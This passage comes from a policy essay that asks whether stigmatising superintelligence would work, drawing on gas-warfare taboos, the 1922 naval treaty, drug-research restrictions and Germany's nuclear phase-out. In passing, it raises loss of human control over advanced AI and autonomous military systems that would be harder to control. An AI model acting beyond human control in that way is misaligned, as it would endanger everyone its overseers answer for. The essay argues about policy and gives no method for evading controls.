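Very few organizations can train a frontier model, though, whereas anyone can distil alcohol in a shed. If companies stopped, armed forces would be more likely to take over the work. After Google gave up Project Maven, the Pentagon used other contractors. A military laboratory has no customers to lose. Katzke and Futerman also expect a system designed for military advantage to act autonomously, which would make it harder to control.

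Taboos can restrain soldiers too. The taboo on gas, for example, helped keep armies unprepared for gas warfare. But for a taboo on superintelligence to restrain armies, officers would also have to see building it as shameful. A campaign that shamed only companies might leave the work to militaries.

### Would safety research suffer?

American law put LSD and psilocybin, the drug in "magic mushrooms", in its most restricted class in 1970. Scientists could still apply for permission to study them as medicines, but such research on patients almost stopped for about two decades. Few universities or funders wanted to be associated with the drugs.

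Research on controlling advanced AI could suffer in the same way, because it usually requires access to advanced AI. Some campaigners already regard safety staff as accomplices. They have some grounds for suspicion, since training models to follow instructions has made the models easier to control and much easier to sell. Sweden's "protection research" also shows that defensive work can serve as cover.

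The Biological Weapons Convention allows work for protective purposes, so a scientist can develop an anthrax vaccine without disgrace. An equivalent exception for AI would probably have to favour research on existing systems by people with no stake in the next system. That would protect much of the field but exclude some useful experiments, because some failures may appear only in more capable models.

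### Systems just below the line

A prohibition can legitimize whatever falls just outside it. The Washington conference that tried to ban gas also produced a 1922 naval treaty that limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns. Most existing cruisers were smaller, but the major navies soon built new ones as close to the limit as they could.

AI companies might do the same with a limit on training or ability, and advertise their largest permitted model as certified safe. The naval treaty also halted a race to build battleships for more than a decade, which most governments thought worth a few large cruisers. The harm from building up to an AI limit would depend on how far the limit was below the dangerous level. A limit like MIRI's leaves a wide margin, so models built up to it might do little harm. If the stigma applied only to systems that vastly outperform every human, an unsafe system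 below that level could still be considered acceptable.

### Do warnings advertise the prize?

Shiro Ishii, the Japanese army doctor who created the biological warfare organization Unit 731, reportedly argued that biological weapons must be effective if the Geneva Protocol had outlawed them. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about a possible German atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme that built the first atomic bomb.

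The payoff example shows why such warnings can backfire. If campaigners persuaded leaders that controlled superintelligence was worth 50 instead of 10, without changing the leaders' estimate of the risk, a state would race alone whenever the chance of disaster was below 33 per cent, rather than 9 per cent. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers now dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them careless about its risks but also less likely to start a war over it.

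However, AI companies and presidents already advertise the rewards of superintelligence, so campaigners could not hide them by staying silent. Campaigners can still choose to emphasize that no owner could command such a machine, since a government that fears its neighbours would find it appealing only if it sounded like something that would conquer the world on the government's behalf.

### What people would go without

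Germany closed its nuclear power stations between 2011 and 2023, after decades of opposition from much of the public. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that in the early years of the phase-out about 1,100 more people died each year, mostly from air pollution, because fossil fuels replaced much of the nuclear power. These deaths drew no protests because no one could tell which ones the closures had caused.

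Opponents of a ban on superintelligence fear much larger losses of this kind. About 60 million people die each year. If a controlled superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. But if losing control would kill all 8 billion people, lowering the chance of that by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, about as many as would be lost in thirteen years of delay. On these figures, a year of delay saves lives on net if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points.

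The calculation favours delay only if people use the time to learn how to control the technology, and lift the prohibition once the danger has passed. A law can include a review date, but a taboo is harder to end because people are ashamed even to suggest breaking it. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for lifting its proposed ban, but under a full taboo few scientists would want to be the first to say that those conditions had been met.
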